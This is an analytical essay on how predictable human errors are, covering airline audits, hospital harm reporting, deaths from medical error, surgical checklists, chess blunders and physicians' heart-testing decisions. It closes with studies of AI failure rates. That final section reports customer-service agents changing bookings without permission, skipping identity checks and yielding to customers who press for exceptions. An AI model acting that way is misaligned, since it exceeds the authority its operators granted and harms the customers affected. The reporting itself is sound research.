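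LOSA observers also record "threats", meaning difficulties from outside the crew, such as thunderstorms or a late change of runway. The average flight had 4.2 threats and three crew errors. About 10% of the threats, or roughly 0.4 per flight, contributed to an error. Unless one threat often led to several errors, most errors happened without any outside difficulty that an observer could connect to them. An airline that knew which flights would face threats would therefore still not know where most of its crews' errors would occur.

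The observed rates are probably too low, since people tend to be more careful when someone is watching. Klinect and colleagues call faked good performance a real concern, though they know of no pilot disciplined as a result of more than 2,200 observed flights. An observer also can't tell that a pilot has misread an instrument if the pilot never mentions the reading or acts on it. 4,500 flights are also far too few to measure the rate of an error that happens once in 100,000 flights.

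Continental used its results to change its training and procedures. A second audit in 2000 found 70% fewer approaches that broke the airline's rules for a stable descent. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison airline, and the figure comes from a Continental manager.

### Harm that hospitals do not record

Researchers have used much the same method to watch nurses give drugs, as in the Sydney study. For most other hospital work, managers depend on staff reports and whatever other monitoring the hospital has. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice checked how much these systems detect.

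In the more recent study, reviewers read the records of 770 patients discharged from hospital in October 2018, all covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient. Inspectors then asked the hospitals whether they had recorded each event. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) reports that, of the 266 events on which hospitals replied, they had recorded 94 (35%) and missed 49%. The inspectors could not tell whether hospitals had recorded the other 16%.

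HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, published in 2012, found that hospitals missed 86% of harm events. It counted an event as captured only if it was in an incident reporting system, while the newer study accepted any surveillance system. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. Staff may therefore be no more likely to file a report than they were before, even though hospitals seem to record a much larger share of harm events.

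In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, staff had not regarded 46% of the missed events as harm, and recording another 18% was not standard practice. The report attributes much of this to narrow definitions. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

Few of the captured events led hospitals to change anything. Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 events on which inspectors had enough information, and 11 of those investigations led to a change such as new training. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside bodies, but they had reported only five. In one fatal case, a patient waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue, and the hospital could not confirm whether it had reported the case to the state.

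Harm to a patient is not always caused by an error. A patient may react badly to a drug that every competent doctor would have prescribed. The best available substitute for an error rate is the share of harm that reviewers consider preventable, but reviewers differ widely on this. The inspector general's reviewers found that 25% of patients had been harmed and that 43% of the harm was preventable. In 2023 David Bates and colleagues published a review of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals, also from 2018. They found harm in a similar share of admissions, 23.6%, but judged only about 23% of the events preventable.

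In a Massachusetts study, Bates and colleagues found preventable harm in 6.8% of admissions and serious preventable harm in about 1%. A hospital that instead used the inspector general's share of harm judged preventable would get a much higher figure from similar patients. The Massachusetts study covered adults of all ages, which may explain some of the difference. Reviewers also have to decide what better care would have achieved, and knowing how the patient fared may bias them.

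### How often diagnoses are wrong

Diagnostic errors are even harder to count. A nurse who gives the wrong drug can compare it with the prescription, but a doctor who misses a disease usually has no reason to suspect a mistake. The correct diagnosis may emerge months later at another hospital, or it may never emerge.

In 2024 Andrew Auerbach and colleagues reviewed the records of 2,428 adults who had died or moved to intensive care at 29 American teaching hospitals. They found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23%, and judged that such errors had contributed to about 7% of the deaths. These patients were among the sickest, so the 23% does not apply to hospital patients in general. A study at one Boston hospital the same year also included patients whose stays had gone well, and estimated that about 7% of general medical patients had suffered a harmful diagnostic error.

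In 2023, David Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated how many Americans die or are permanently disabled each year after a misdiagnosis. For each of a set of serious diseases, they multiplied the number of cases by the share that doctors miss and the share of missed cases that end in serious harm. They then scaled the result up to all diseases and arrived at 795,000, with a plausible range of roughly 600,000 to one million. The total depends on many assumptions. The differences between diseases are more useful for anticipating errors. Estimated miss rates ran from 1.5% for heart attacks to 62% for spinal abscesses, so a hospital can expect that a doctor who sees a patient with a spinal abscess will probably miss it at first, although it can't tell from these rates which patients with back pain have one.

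### The dispute over deaths from medical error

Published estimates of American hospital deaths from medical error differ by a factor of about ten, even though deaths might seem easier to count than other harm.

*To Err Is Human*, a 1999 Institute of Medicine report, estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 patients a year in US hospitals. In 2016 Martin Makary and Michael Daniel estimated 251,454 and called medical error the third leading cause of death in the United States. Their figure is the average of four earlier results, each scaled up to all US hospital admissions. Three of the four came from reviews that together covered about 4,000 patients, 35 of whom had died after harm from their care. One review with nine such deaths implied 400,000 a year nationally, while another with 14 implied 135,000.

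Critics objected that a few dozen deaths could not support a national estimate. They also pointed out that the reviews were designed to count harm, which can contribute to the death of a very ill patient who would have died even without the error.

Reviews that start from deaths give much lower numbers. In 2020 Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues pooled eight studies of patients who had died in hospital and found that reviewers considered 3.1% of the deaths preventable, which would mean about 22,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Those figures imply about 715,000 hospital deaths a year in total. If Makary and Daniel's figure were right, medical error would have caused more than a third of them.

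Even with the same records, estimates of preventable deaths depend heavily on what reviewers are asked. In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had doctors review 111 deaths at American veterans' hospitals. The reviewers rated 22.7% as at least possibly preventable and 6.0% as probably or definitely preventable. When they also considered how long the patients would otherwise have lived, they estimated that with the best care only 0.5% would have lived another three months or more with a clear mind.

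Makary and Daniel were right that medical errors don't show up on death certificates, and none of these estimates covers deaths from errors in clinics or nursing homes. But for hospitals, the evidence supports a figure in the tens of thousands of deaths much better than a quarter of a million. Neither figure measures how many errors doctors and nurses make, since most errors don't kill anyone and some deaths follow several errors.

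### Wrong-site surgery and objects left behind

Better counting would matter less if knowing about an error were enough to prevent it. Operating on the wrong part of the body and leaving something such as a sponge inside the patient are a good test of whether it is, because everyone in an operating theatre knows that these errors can happen. American hospitals call them "never events".

Since 2004 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has required staff to check the patient's identity and the planned procedure, mark the surgical site, and confirm all of this aloud in a "time-out" just before the first cut. Nurses also count sponges and instruments before and after the operation to avoid leaving any inside the patient.

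These errors still happen. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) lists the following reports:

| Year | Wrong surgery | Objects left in patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 94 | 105 |
| 2021 | 118 | 97 |
| 2022 | 89 | 99 |
| 2023 | 112 | 110 |
| 2024 | 127 | 119 |

"Wrong surgery" includes operating on the wrong patient, performing the wrong procedure and using the wrong implant, but 86 of the 127 cases in 2024 were at the wrong site. In 48 of those 86, the surgeon or another clinician worked on the wrong side of the body.

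The numbers are slightly higher than in 2015, when the trade publication OR Manager reported 111 and 116, but the increase doesn't show that the safeguards are failing. Hospitals report most of these events voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warns against reading any trend into the numbers. According to OR Manager, fewer than 2% of such serious events reach the commission. If that share rose from 1% to 2%, reports would double even if surgery were just as safe as before.

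A separate estimate also suggests that the 119 cases are an undercount. *Retained Surgical Items Reports on the Rise*, from AORN, the American association of operating-room nurses, estimates that objects are left behind in one in 10,000 procedures. At that rate, 119 cases would correspond to about 1.2 million procedures, a small fraction of those American surgeons perform in a year. State figures are incomplete too. Texas Public Radio's *New investigation reveals hundreds of Texans have suffered* (2026) describes a newspaper investigation that found at least 200 reported never events a year in Texas hospitals. The journalists thought the real number was probably higher.

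Investigations of individual cases are more informative than the totals, and they often find that staff skipped or rushed the safeguard. Missing or incomplete time-outs made up 10% of the 1,520 factors that contributed to wrong surgeries in 2024. There were about 12 factors per case, so the roughly 152 involving time-outs outnumber the operations. Time-out failures may therefore have played a part in most of the cases.

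Minnesota requires hospitals and surgical centres to report these events. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Adverse Health Events Chartbook* (2026) attributes them to "drift", in which staff gradually become less strict about time-outs and counts. The rarity of the events may encourage drift. If an object is left inside a patient once in 10,000 procedures, a nurse could count sponges for years without ever seeing a count prevent an injury. Radiologists who rarely see a cancer become less ready to report one, and something similar may happen to people whose checks rarely find a mistake.

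Some errors also happen in places or forms that the safeguards don't fit well. In Minnesota, only 49% of the objects were left in patients in an operating room, and 40% were packing that staff had inserted deliberately and meant to remove later. Everyone listed "object left in patient" as a possible error, but forgotten packing needed a different remedy from a forgotten sponge. A count at the end of the operation can't prevent it, because the packing is supposed to be there then and someone has to remember to remove it days later. Among the wrong-side cases reported to the Joint Commission, a third were nerve blocks or pain injections.

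Marking and time-outs may still prevent many wrong-site operations. Nobody knows how many there would be without these safeguards, and finding out would require comparing hospitals with and without them.

### Two studies of the surgical checklist

Researchers have made this kind of comparison for a broader safeguard, the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. The team reads out items before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. These items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation, antibiotics, and the count of instruments and sponges.

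In the original study, published in 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues compared patients at eight hospitals around the world, some rich and some poor, before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist. Five years later, David Urbach and colleagues made the same comparison at 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the province had required hospitals to report publicly whether they used the checklist.

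| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

In the first study, the death rate fell by almost half. In Ontario, the drop was small and could be due to chance. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which leaves room for a modest benefit but rules out one as large as in the first study.

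The Ontario hospitals may have had less to gain, since their death rate was already lower than the rate the first group reached with the checklist. Staff may also have used the checklist differently. The eight hospitals in the first group had volunteered, and a research team helped them introduce it. The Ontario hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon isn't paying attention. Defenders of the checklist made this argument, and the drift in Minnesota gives it some support. But the argument is hard to test if any disappointing result is taken as proof that staff didn't use the checklist properly.

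The first study had no comparison group, so other changes at the eight hospitals could have contributed to its results, and staff knew that researchers were collecting data. The Ontario study also lacked a comparison group, but it is the better guide to what happens when a government requires a checklist, because its sample was much larger and came from ordinary hospitals.

Neither study could show whether the checklist prevents never events. At one object left behind per 10,000 procedures, Ontario would have about 11 cases in each period, and even a drop from 11 to five could easily be due to chance.

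### Why airlines have better records than hospitals

Much of the difference between aviation and medicine comes from the work itself. Crews who fly the same aircraft follow the same written procedures, so an observer can see when a pilot departs from them, and a LOSA panel can check the error against a manual. Patients with the same disease may have different histories, other illnesses and different wishes, so several treatments may be reasonable, and doctors reviewing a chart argue about whether harm was preventable. The outcome of a flight is also known within hours, while a diagnosis may take months to prove wrong.

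Airliners carry recorders that store the aircraft's movements and the crew's voices, but most operating theatres have nothing similar. Someone reviewing a patient's chart depends on notes that the people involved wrote themselves.

Pilots also have more reason to report. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional breach that a pilot reports within ten days. Hospitals are also protected by a 2005 law that keeps information confidential when they share it with approved patient safety organisations. But the inspector general had to leave these reports out of its count because they were confidential, so the law may have encouraged hospitals to report while preventing outsiders from seeing how much they reported. LOSA publishes totals while keeping individual crews anonymous.

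Hospitals have also lacked common definitions. According to the American College of Surgeons, surgeons worked with overlapping lists of reportable events, which sometimes described the same event differently. In 2026 the Joint Commission and the National Quality Forum, a body that sets standards for measuring care, introduced a single list of 28 events. This should make future records easier to compare with each other, though not with older ones. The agencies agreed to the inspector general's broader proposal for a common taxonomy of patient harm, but it was still listed as unimplemented afterward.

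The LOSA figures cover only airline crews who follow detailed procedures, at companies that invited observers in. They do not describe private pilots, let alone surgeons, and many lawyers, managers and engineers do work that nobody has ever observed in this way. This matters because people who say that professionals' errors are well understood often have pilots in mind. Even for airline crews, nobody can use a LOSA to predict which errors a particular pilot is likely to make, because observers leave out names, dates and flight numbers so that pilots will agree to be watched.

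## Predicting individual errors from records of decisions

In some kinds of work, records include every decision, what the person knew at the time, and enough later evidence to show whether the decision was right. With thousands or millions of these records, researchers can train a statistical model to predict which decisions people will get wrong.

A model that predicts individual errors is trained on the facts available before each decision and a label showing whether the person erred. It learns which facts go with errors, whereas machine learning models usually learn to give the right answer. Researchers test it on records held back from training, because a model can do well on the records it learned from by memorising them. King and colleagues' model of drug orders worked this way, but its labels came from clinicians who had caught their own mistakes, so it could not learn from errors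 that nobody noticed.

### Chess endings with a known right answer

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) avoided that problem by studying chess positions with no more than six pieces. Computers have solved all of these by working backwards from every possible final position, and have stored the results of perfect play in a "tablebase". A player who turns a won position into a draw, or a drawn one into a loss, has therefore made an indisputable error, which Anderson and colleagues call a blunder.

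The data consist of 24.6 million decisions from amateur games on an internet chess server and 880,000 from tournaments between the world's strongest players. The measure of each position's difficulty is its "blunder potential", the share of legal moves that are blunders. If five of a player's ten legal moves are blunders, the blunder potential is 0.5, and someone who chose at random would blunder half the time.

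Real players do much better than that, and a simple formula roughly fits their results:

chance of a blunder = *b* / [*c* × (*n* − *b*) + *b*]

Here *n* is the number of legal moves, *b* is the number of blunders among them, and *c* is how many times likelier a player is to choose any one safe move than any one blunder. The best fit for *c* was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players, which gives these chances:

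| Blunders among ten legal moves | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 6% | 1% |
| Nine | 38% | 8% |

According to the formula, a top player with only one safe move errs more often than an amateur with five. In a starker example from the actual games, players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when the blunder potential was 0.9 than weak amateurs rated 1200 did when it was 0.3.

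Anderson and colleagues tested how well they could predict blunders in a set of 600,000 amateur decisions. Half were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions based on measures of the position's difficulty were right for 75% of decisions, and those based on blunder potential alone were right for 73%. Using only the two players' ratings gave 55%, and using only the time left on the clock gave 53%. Adding ratings and time to the measures of difficulty did not improve the predictions.

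Skill predicted blunders poorly, even though a player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200, because a small advantage on each move adds up over a game. Skill predicts blunders better when difficulty is held constant. In 25 positions that had each produced more than 500 blunders, rating alone predicted with 62% accuracy whether a player would blunder. Time mattered little because the error rate hardly changed until players had about ten seconds left.

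The 75% would look less impressive in ordinary play, where blunders are much rarer. In the games the test was drawn from, players blundered on about 4.5% of decisions. If the model were equally accurate on blunders and safe moves, it would catch about 34 of the 45 blunders in every 1,000 decisions. It would also raise about 240 false alarms, so only one warning in eight would be correct.

Using blunder potential as a predictor also requires already knowing which moves are blunders, and anyone who knows that could tell the player what to do. Similarly, a hospital can't count the wrong diagnoses open to a doctor before it knows the right one. But the finding that the situation matters more than the person may well apply in other fields. Reason's account of railway signals also suggests this.

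### What chess players could foresee

Some positions recurred thousands of times, so Anderson and colleagues could compare how players of different strengths handled the same problem. In several common positions, skill made no difference to how often players blundered, and in several others the stronger players blundered more often, although one would expect them to blunder less in most cases.

Strategy does not seem to explain this. In the published examples, the player to move could force a win, and the worst possible result was a draw, so throwing away the win brought no later benefit. Anderson and colleagues do not offer an explanation. Stronger players may have learned a rule that works in most similar endings and apply it where it fails, which Reason would call a rule-based mistake. Whatever the cause, the most skilled person would not be an employer's safest choice in these cases.

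The researchers used an online quiz to test whether chess players could already tell where others go wrong. Each question showed two positions from real games, with the players' ratings and remaining time, and asked in which one White had blundered. The 720 participants gave about 6,000 answers and were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the model. Accuracy at picking the riskier of two cases measures the same thing as the AUROC, so these results are roughly equivalent to AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.79.

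The quiz shows that chess players could foresee much of human error, although they missed some of what could be predicted from a single number. It does not show that the model captured human error better than they did, because the model had information from the tablebase while the people had to work out the endings themselves.

### Models that imitate human moves

Tablebases cover only the last stage of a game. For the rest, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine chess programs designed to play the move a person would choose instead of the best one. Each learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band.

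A player typically has more than 30 legal moves. Maia's best version predicted the move people played 52.9% of the time, compared with 46% for the best ordinary chess engine tested. Weakening a strong engine by limiting how far ahead it could look did not make it play like a weak human. Such engines still matched strong players' moves at least as often as weak players' moves.

Maia was less accurate when people played badly. *Maia-2* (2024), which introduced a single model for players of all strengths, suggests this is because people are trying to play well, so they tend to agree on good moves, while their bad moves are more random. The newer model improved most on errors and blunders, but these remained harder to predict than good moves.

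The 2020 research also included a separate model that predicted whether a player's next move would be a blunder. Outside the solved endings, the researchers had to rely on a chess engine's judgement, and they counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. On a test set with equal numbers of blunders and other moves, the model was right 67.7% of the time when given only the board position, and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings, the time left and the engine's evaluation of the position.

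Predictions were more accurate for groups of players than for individual moves. For positions that had occurred more than ten times, a model predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of the players had blundered. Grouping players averages out some of the noise in individual choices. But these positions came almost entirely from the beginnings and ends of games, so they may also have been easier to predict.

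*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, the newest version. It predicted 57.1% of human moves in a standard test, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia and 52.0% for Maia-2. The test leaves out the rest of a game once either player's clock falls below 30 seconds, so it excludes the last few seconds, when amateurs in the tablebase study blundered most. A model that predicts more moves also doesn't necessarily predict more errors. When researchers used the original Maia to predict blunders in 2020, it did far worse than the model built for that purpose.

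Monroe and colleagues also describe earlier work in which models predicted one person's moves better after further training on that person's games. An employer with enough records might be able to do the same for its staff, but few employees make thousands of comparable decisions that an employer could record.

Some of what these models learn is already familiar to chess players. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of teams that combine different chess programs, draws on an earlier account of "invisible moves", good moves that people tend to overlook. People favour captures and checks over quieter moves, and notice moves in the centre more readily than those at the edge. Maia also favoured captures and checks, and it chose moves at the edge less often than an ordinary engine. People are also said to overlook backward moves, but Maia chose these no less often than the engine did.

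### Heart tests that doctors should or should not have ordered

Medicine has no equivalent of a tablebase. A doctor in an emergency department has to decide whether a patient with nausea or a tight chest might have a blocked artery in the heart. Doctors can test for this by monitoring the heart under strain or by putting an instrument into the arteries to look for the blockage. The tests are expensive, and the second can cause a stroke or kidney failure, but missing a blockage can kill the patient.

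*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. The researchers trained a model on most of the records and evaluated it on the rest, which were a third of the total according to the introduction and a quarter according to the methods section. For each patient, the model used up to 16,405 facts available on arrival, including age, symptoms, past diagnoses and earlier test results. It estimated the chance that a test would lead to treatment, either a small tube to open the artery or bypass surgery.

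Doctors ordered a test in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to treatment. The tests cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, within a common American standard for good value of $150,000, but 62% of them did not meet that standard. Testing the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk cost $1.35 million per year of life saved, compared with $46,017 for the fifth with the highest.

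Hospitals earn money from tests, so doctors might have ordered these needless ones even while knowing that the patients probably didn't need them. The needless tests therefore do not prove that doctors misjudged the risk. But the financial motive can't explain why doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk group.

### Separating error from private knowledge

One objection is that the doctors had information the model lacked. They could see whether a patient was pale or sweating, and they had the results of any X-ray or electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

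Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that this reply was partly right. The model implied that testing all the high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested would produce 2,738 more positive results, an implausibly high number about ten times the 266 that doctors found in the same set of records. When the researchers added ECG recordings for the patients who had them, the estimated risk fell for 97.5% of patients, and for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. A study that treated every disagreement between doctor and model as the doctor's error would have greatly overestimated doctors' errors.

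The researchers therefore counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late-diagnosed heart attacks among untested patients over the next 30 days. Existing guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such events exceeds 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients but 15.6% among those in the highest-risk group, so many patients in that group were in danger, whatever else their doctors knew about them.

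Doctors might still have recognised the danger but judged a patient too frail for treatment. To try to exclude such patients, the researchers left out people aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as dementia or advanced cancer, according to the study's appendix (2021). They also reasoned that a doctor who suspected a heart problem would at least order an ECG, which is cheap and safe even for frail patients. Among high-risk patients who had neither a heart test nor an ECG, 4.3% had one of the serious events within 30 days. This rate is still more than twice the guideline level and suggests that the doctors had not suspected a heart problem.

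The last check used differences between shifts. Some teams order more tests than others, and patients don't choose which team will be on duty. If doctors were right not to test the untested patients, being seen by a team that orders more tests should not help those patients. Being seen by such a team made no detectable difference for patients overall. Among the highest-risk fifth, however, the death rate within a year was 2.6 percentage points lower on the shifts that tested most than on those that tested least, a reduction of about a third.

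The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. In the paper's example, a high-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of being tested in the tenth of shifts with the most testing and a 16.8% chance in the tenth with the least. If this gap of about three points caused the whole fall in deaths, more than eight in ten of the extra tests would have had to prevent a death within a year. A different method of grouping shifts gives a much wider gap, from 5.8% to 32.3%, which would require about one extra test in ten to prevent a death. But this method probably exaggerates the gap, because it sorts shifts partly by how many of these same patients were tested.

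A team that orders more tests may also be more careful in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better care in general should have helped low-risk patients too. This only partly answers the objection, because low-risk patients have little to gain from a more careful team. The shift comparison is best read as support for the 30-day results, which are stronger evidence that doctors overlooked some patients.

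### Which biases the records reveal

One reason the doctors' decisions differed from the model's estimates is that doctors seem to use too few facts. The simplified model that best predicted whom doctors would test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224. Doctors gave most of the 49 about the right weight but neglected many others that were individually minor and collectively important.

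Doctors also seemed to give too much weight to symptoms and basic details such as age, and too little to earlier laboratory results and vital signs. For example, patients who complained of chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's idea that people judge by what stands out and by how closely a case resembles the stereotype, which for a heart attack is chest pain.

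Comparing thousands of decisions with predictions based only on earlier information avoids the hindsight bias that affected Zwaan and colleagues' physicians. But it doesn't show what any doctor was thinking, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this part of their work exploratory. A patient with chest pain may also look ill in ways that nobody records. However, adding symptoms didn't improve the model's predictions of which tests would lead to treatment, and it probably would have if the symptoms had signalled some hidden danger.

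### How far the heart study can be trusted

The main results come from one hospital with a strong reputation, so the researchers repeated part of the analysis on 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients. They judged 52.6% of the tests in this sample to be poor value, and again found high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested. But insurance claims don't include ECGs or laboratory results, so the researchers couldn't repeat the checks for private knowledge that make the hospital study persuasive.

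They are also much less certain about how many patients needed a test but didn't get one. Their estimates for the hospital range from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number tested, depending on whether they count only the group with a clear fall in deaths or everyone for whom a test seems good value.

The model also does not predict individual errors with much precision. The two highest-risk groups contained 0.9% of the untested patients and about 7% of the serious events that followed. That is far better than choosing patients at random, and a hospital could reasonably ask a second doctor to look at the patients in these groups. But more than 90% of the patients flagged would have no such event within 30 days, and the model would miss most of those who did. Some of the missed events would not be errors, since some heart attacks could not have been foreseen on the day of the visit.

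These errors became visible only when someone built a better predictor. Before that, the hospital could tell that its tests were good value on average, but not which decisions had been unwise. A more accurate model might reveal more mistakes, and it might also show that some decisions that now look like mistakes were sound. The share of medical errors that are "predictable" therefore depends on the records and methods available.

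### Language models that predict people

Chess programs and hospital models each cover one kind of decision, but Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, is meant to predict and simulate human behaviour across many different tasks. Its developers present this generality as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

Critics object more to the claim that Centaur models human thought than to its predictions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, since it proposes no mechanism by which people think and could just as well learn to predict data unrelated to humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can give the same answers in entirely different ways, so matching people's choices does not show that a model thinks as they do.

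An organisation that only wants to know where its staff will err could accept both objections and still use the predictions. A bigger concern is whether they will hold when the work changes. Someone who knows why people make an error can work out whether a new screen or procedure will prevent it. A model that has only learned which choices usually follow which situations may fail without warning in a new situation. Choices in psychology experiments also differ greatly from the decisions of a surgeon or pilot.

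A more direct approach is to ask a language model where people have gone wrong. Byun and Wilder (2026) did this with GPT-5 and a smaller version of it in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. In one test, they showed the model a summary of human forecasts and told it to estimate how far off these were, then adjust its own forecast by twice that amount in the opposite direction.

They used two collections of human forecasts. One had 181 questions about future events, and the other covered the results of 43 social science experiments. The scores below are average squared errors, so lower is better:

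| | Future events | Social science experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.514 | 0.0104 |
| Model, ordinary forecast | 0.451 | 0.0285 |
| Model, told to correct human error | 0.506 | 0.0230 |

Trying to correct human error made the model worse at forecasting events and somewhat better at forecasting experiments, but its error on experiments was still more than twice that of the people it was supposed to correct. One reason may be that the model shared their mistakes and so could not detect them. On the questions about events, its errors had a correlation of 0.963 with the human ones before the correction and 0.995 after it.

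The results are weak evidence that language models can't predict human error. Byun and Wilder scored the final forecasts, not the estimates of human error, and doubling the adjustment could make a forecast worse even when the estimate was right. The scores for future events are also strangely poor. Someone who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25, about half the error of the human forecasters, so the questions or the scoring may have been unusual.

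Another of their tests suggests that what is learned about human error on some topics may not apply to others. The researchers worked out the best way to combine human and AI forecasts on some topics, then applied it to a topic they had left out. On several topics this worked about as well as fitting a new combination, but for experiments on attitudes to immigration the average squared error was about six times as high.

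### Patterns that the professions had not charted

The chess and heart studies show that people's errors follow patterns strong enough to predict them much better than chance. Researchers found these patterns in large sets of records, and the experts had identified only part of them. The chess players who took the quiz knew roughly which positions were dangerous. Doctors had guidelines on whom to test and had long known that emergency departments miss some heart attacks. Before heart tests became common, emergency departments missed 2% to 11% of blockages. These figures gave the rate of the error but did not show which patients doctors were most likely to overlook.

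This gap in knowledge affected policy. Rewarding doctors for ordering fewer tests can do harm if they misjudge who is at risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe the common view behind such rewards, which is that doctors judge risk correctly but order too many tests because they are paid for them. In the Medicare data, hospitals that tested less tested fewer patients at every level of risk, including those most likely to need a test.

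Some doctors may have learned part of the pattern without anyone writing it down. With each additional year of experience, doctors were slightly less likely to test the lowest-risk patients and 0.58 percentage points more likely to test the highest-risk ones. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that professionals can improve through practice without being able to tell a colleague or employer which errors they still make.

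Few other professions could produce such a chart today, because their members rarely find out what the right decision would have been. The chess researchers had the tablebase, and the heart researchers could link untested patients to records of later hospital visits and deaths. A manager who rejects a job applicant usually doesn't learn how that person would have done, so a company may have records of thousands of hiring decisions that don't show which were mistakes.

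## How well AI failures can be predicted

The researchers who studied chess endings and heart tests could chart people's errors because they had thousands of decisions and a way to tell which were wrong. Both are easier to get for an AI system. Researchers can give a language model 10,000 questions with known answers, then repeat the questions a minute later without the model remembering its first answers.

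Such tests can check Schneier and Sanders's claims that AI errors are spread evenly across subjects and that they come without warning because a model's answers sound just as confident when they are wrong.

### Two findings from 2024

In 2024 Lexin Zhou and colleagues published tests of several families of language models on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The models failed more often on questions that people found harder. But the researchers found no level of difficulty at which the models were fully reliable, and models that could do hard sums still got some easy ones wrong. Newer models were less likely to decline a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer.

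The same year, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people decide what a model can do. They collected about 19,000 examples of people revising their expectations after seeing how a question was answered. People tended to generalise from one answer to the next as they would with another person, but models often didn't fit that pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its good answers had led them to trust it too much.

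Both studies tested models that are now old. They also left open whether something better than ordinary intuition could predict the failures.

### Charting a customer-service agent

Researchers can already list many of an AI system's errors, measure their rates and identify some conditions that raise those rates. Rabanser and colleagues did all three with agents built on 15 models, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They scored the agents on twelve measures, using tasks from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA questions require an agent to search the web, read files and run code. In the τ-bench tasks, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks and excluded the rest because of faults such as wrong answer keys.

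The τ-bench analysis covered four kinds of rule-breaking: changing a booking without permission, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping identity checks, and giving in to customers who press for exceptions. Wrong amounts were the most common problem for every model.

Rates of rule-breaking have fallen sharply. Princeton's online results page *Claude 3 Haiku* implies that this model, from March 2024, broke a rule in 64% of tasks. Princeton puts the figure for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, at 6%. A language model judged what counted as a violation, so both figures include any mistakes it made.

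To study conditions, the researchers made a fifth of the agents' calls to outside tools fail, for example by timing out, and most agents still performed well. Performance fell more when the researchers reworded requests with typos and abbreviations but kept the meaning the same, which makes such wording a performance shaping factor for some agents. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, shows that agents kept between 76% and 96% of their usual success. At 76%, an agent that normally completes 60 tasks in 100 would complete about 46.

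### Whether errors are evenly scattered

On GAIA, every model did worse on tasks that required more steps. The time a task takes a skilled person also helps predict whether a model will fail. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in March 2025 that the best models almost always completed tasks that took people less than four minutes, but completed fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours. Most of the tasks involved software.

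METR summarises each model by its "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour, and its odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles. It will complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Someone who knows the horizon can therefore estimate how often the model will fail at tasks of a given length, but not which of those tasks it will fail.

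Errors also cluster by subject. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) used 4,900 school maths problems, each labelled with one of 49 skills from the American curriculum. It defined a skill as a weak spot if the model got at least a third of the problems testing it wrong. GPT-3.5 had five weak spots, which contained 37.6% of its errors. Five skills would contain about 10% if errors were spread evenly and each skill had the same number of problems. GPT-4o had one weak spot, which contained 11.2% of its errors, compared with an expected 2%. The study left out one skill on which accuracy was 0%, so errors in the full set were even more uneven.

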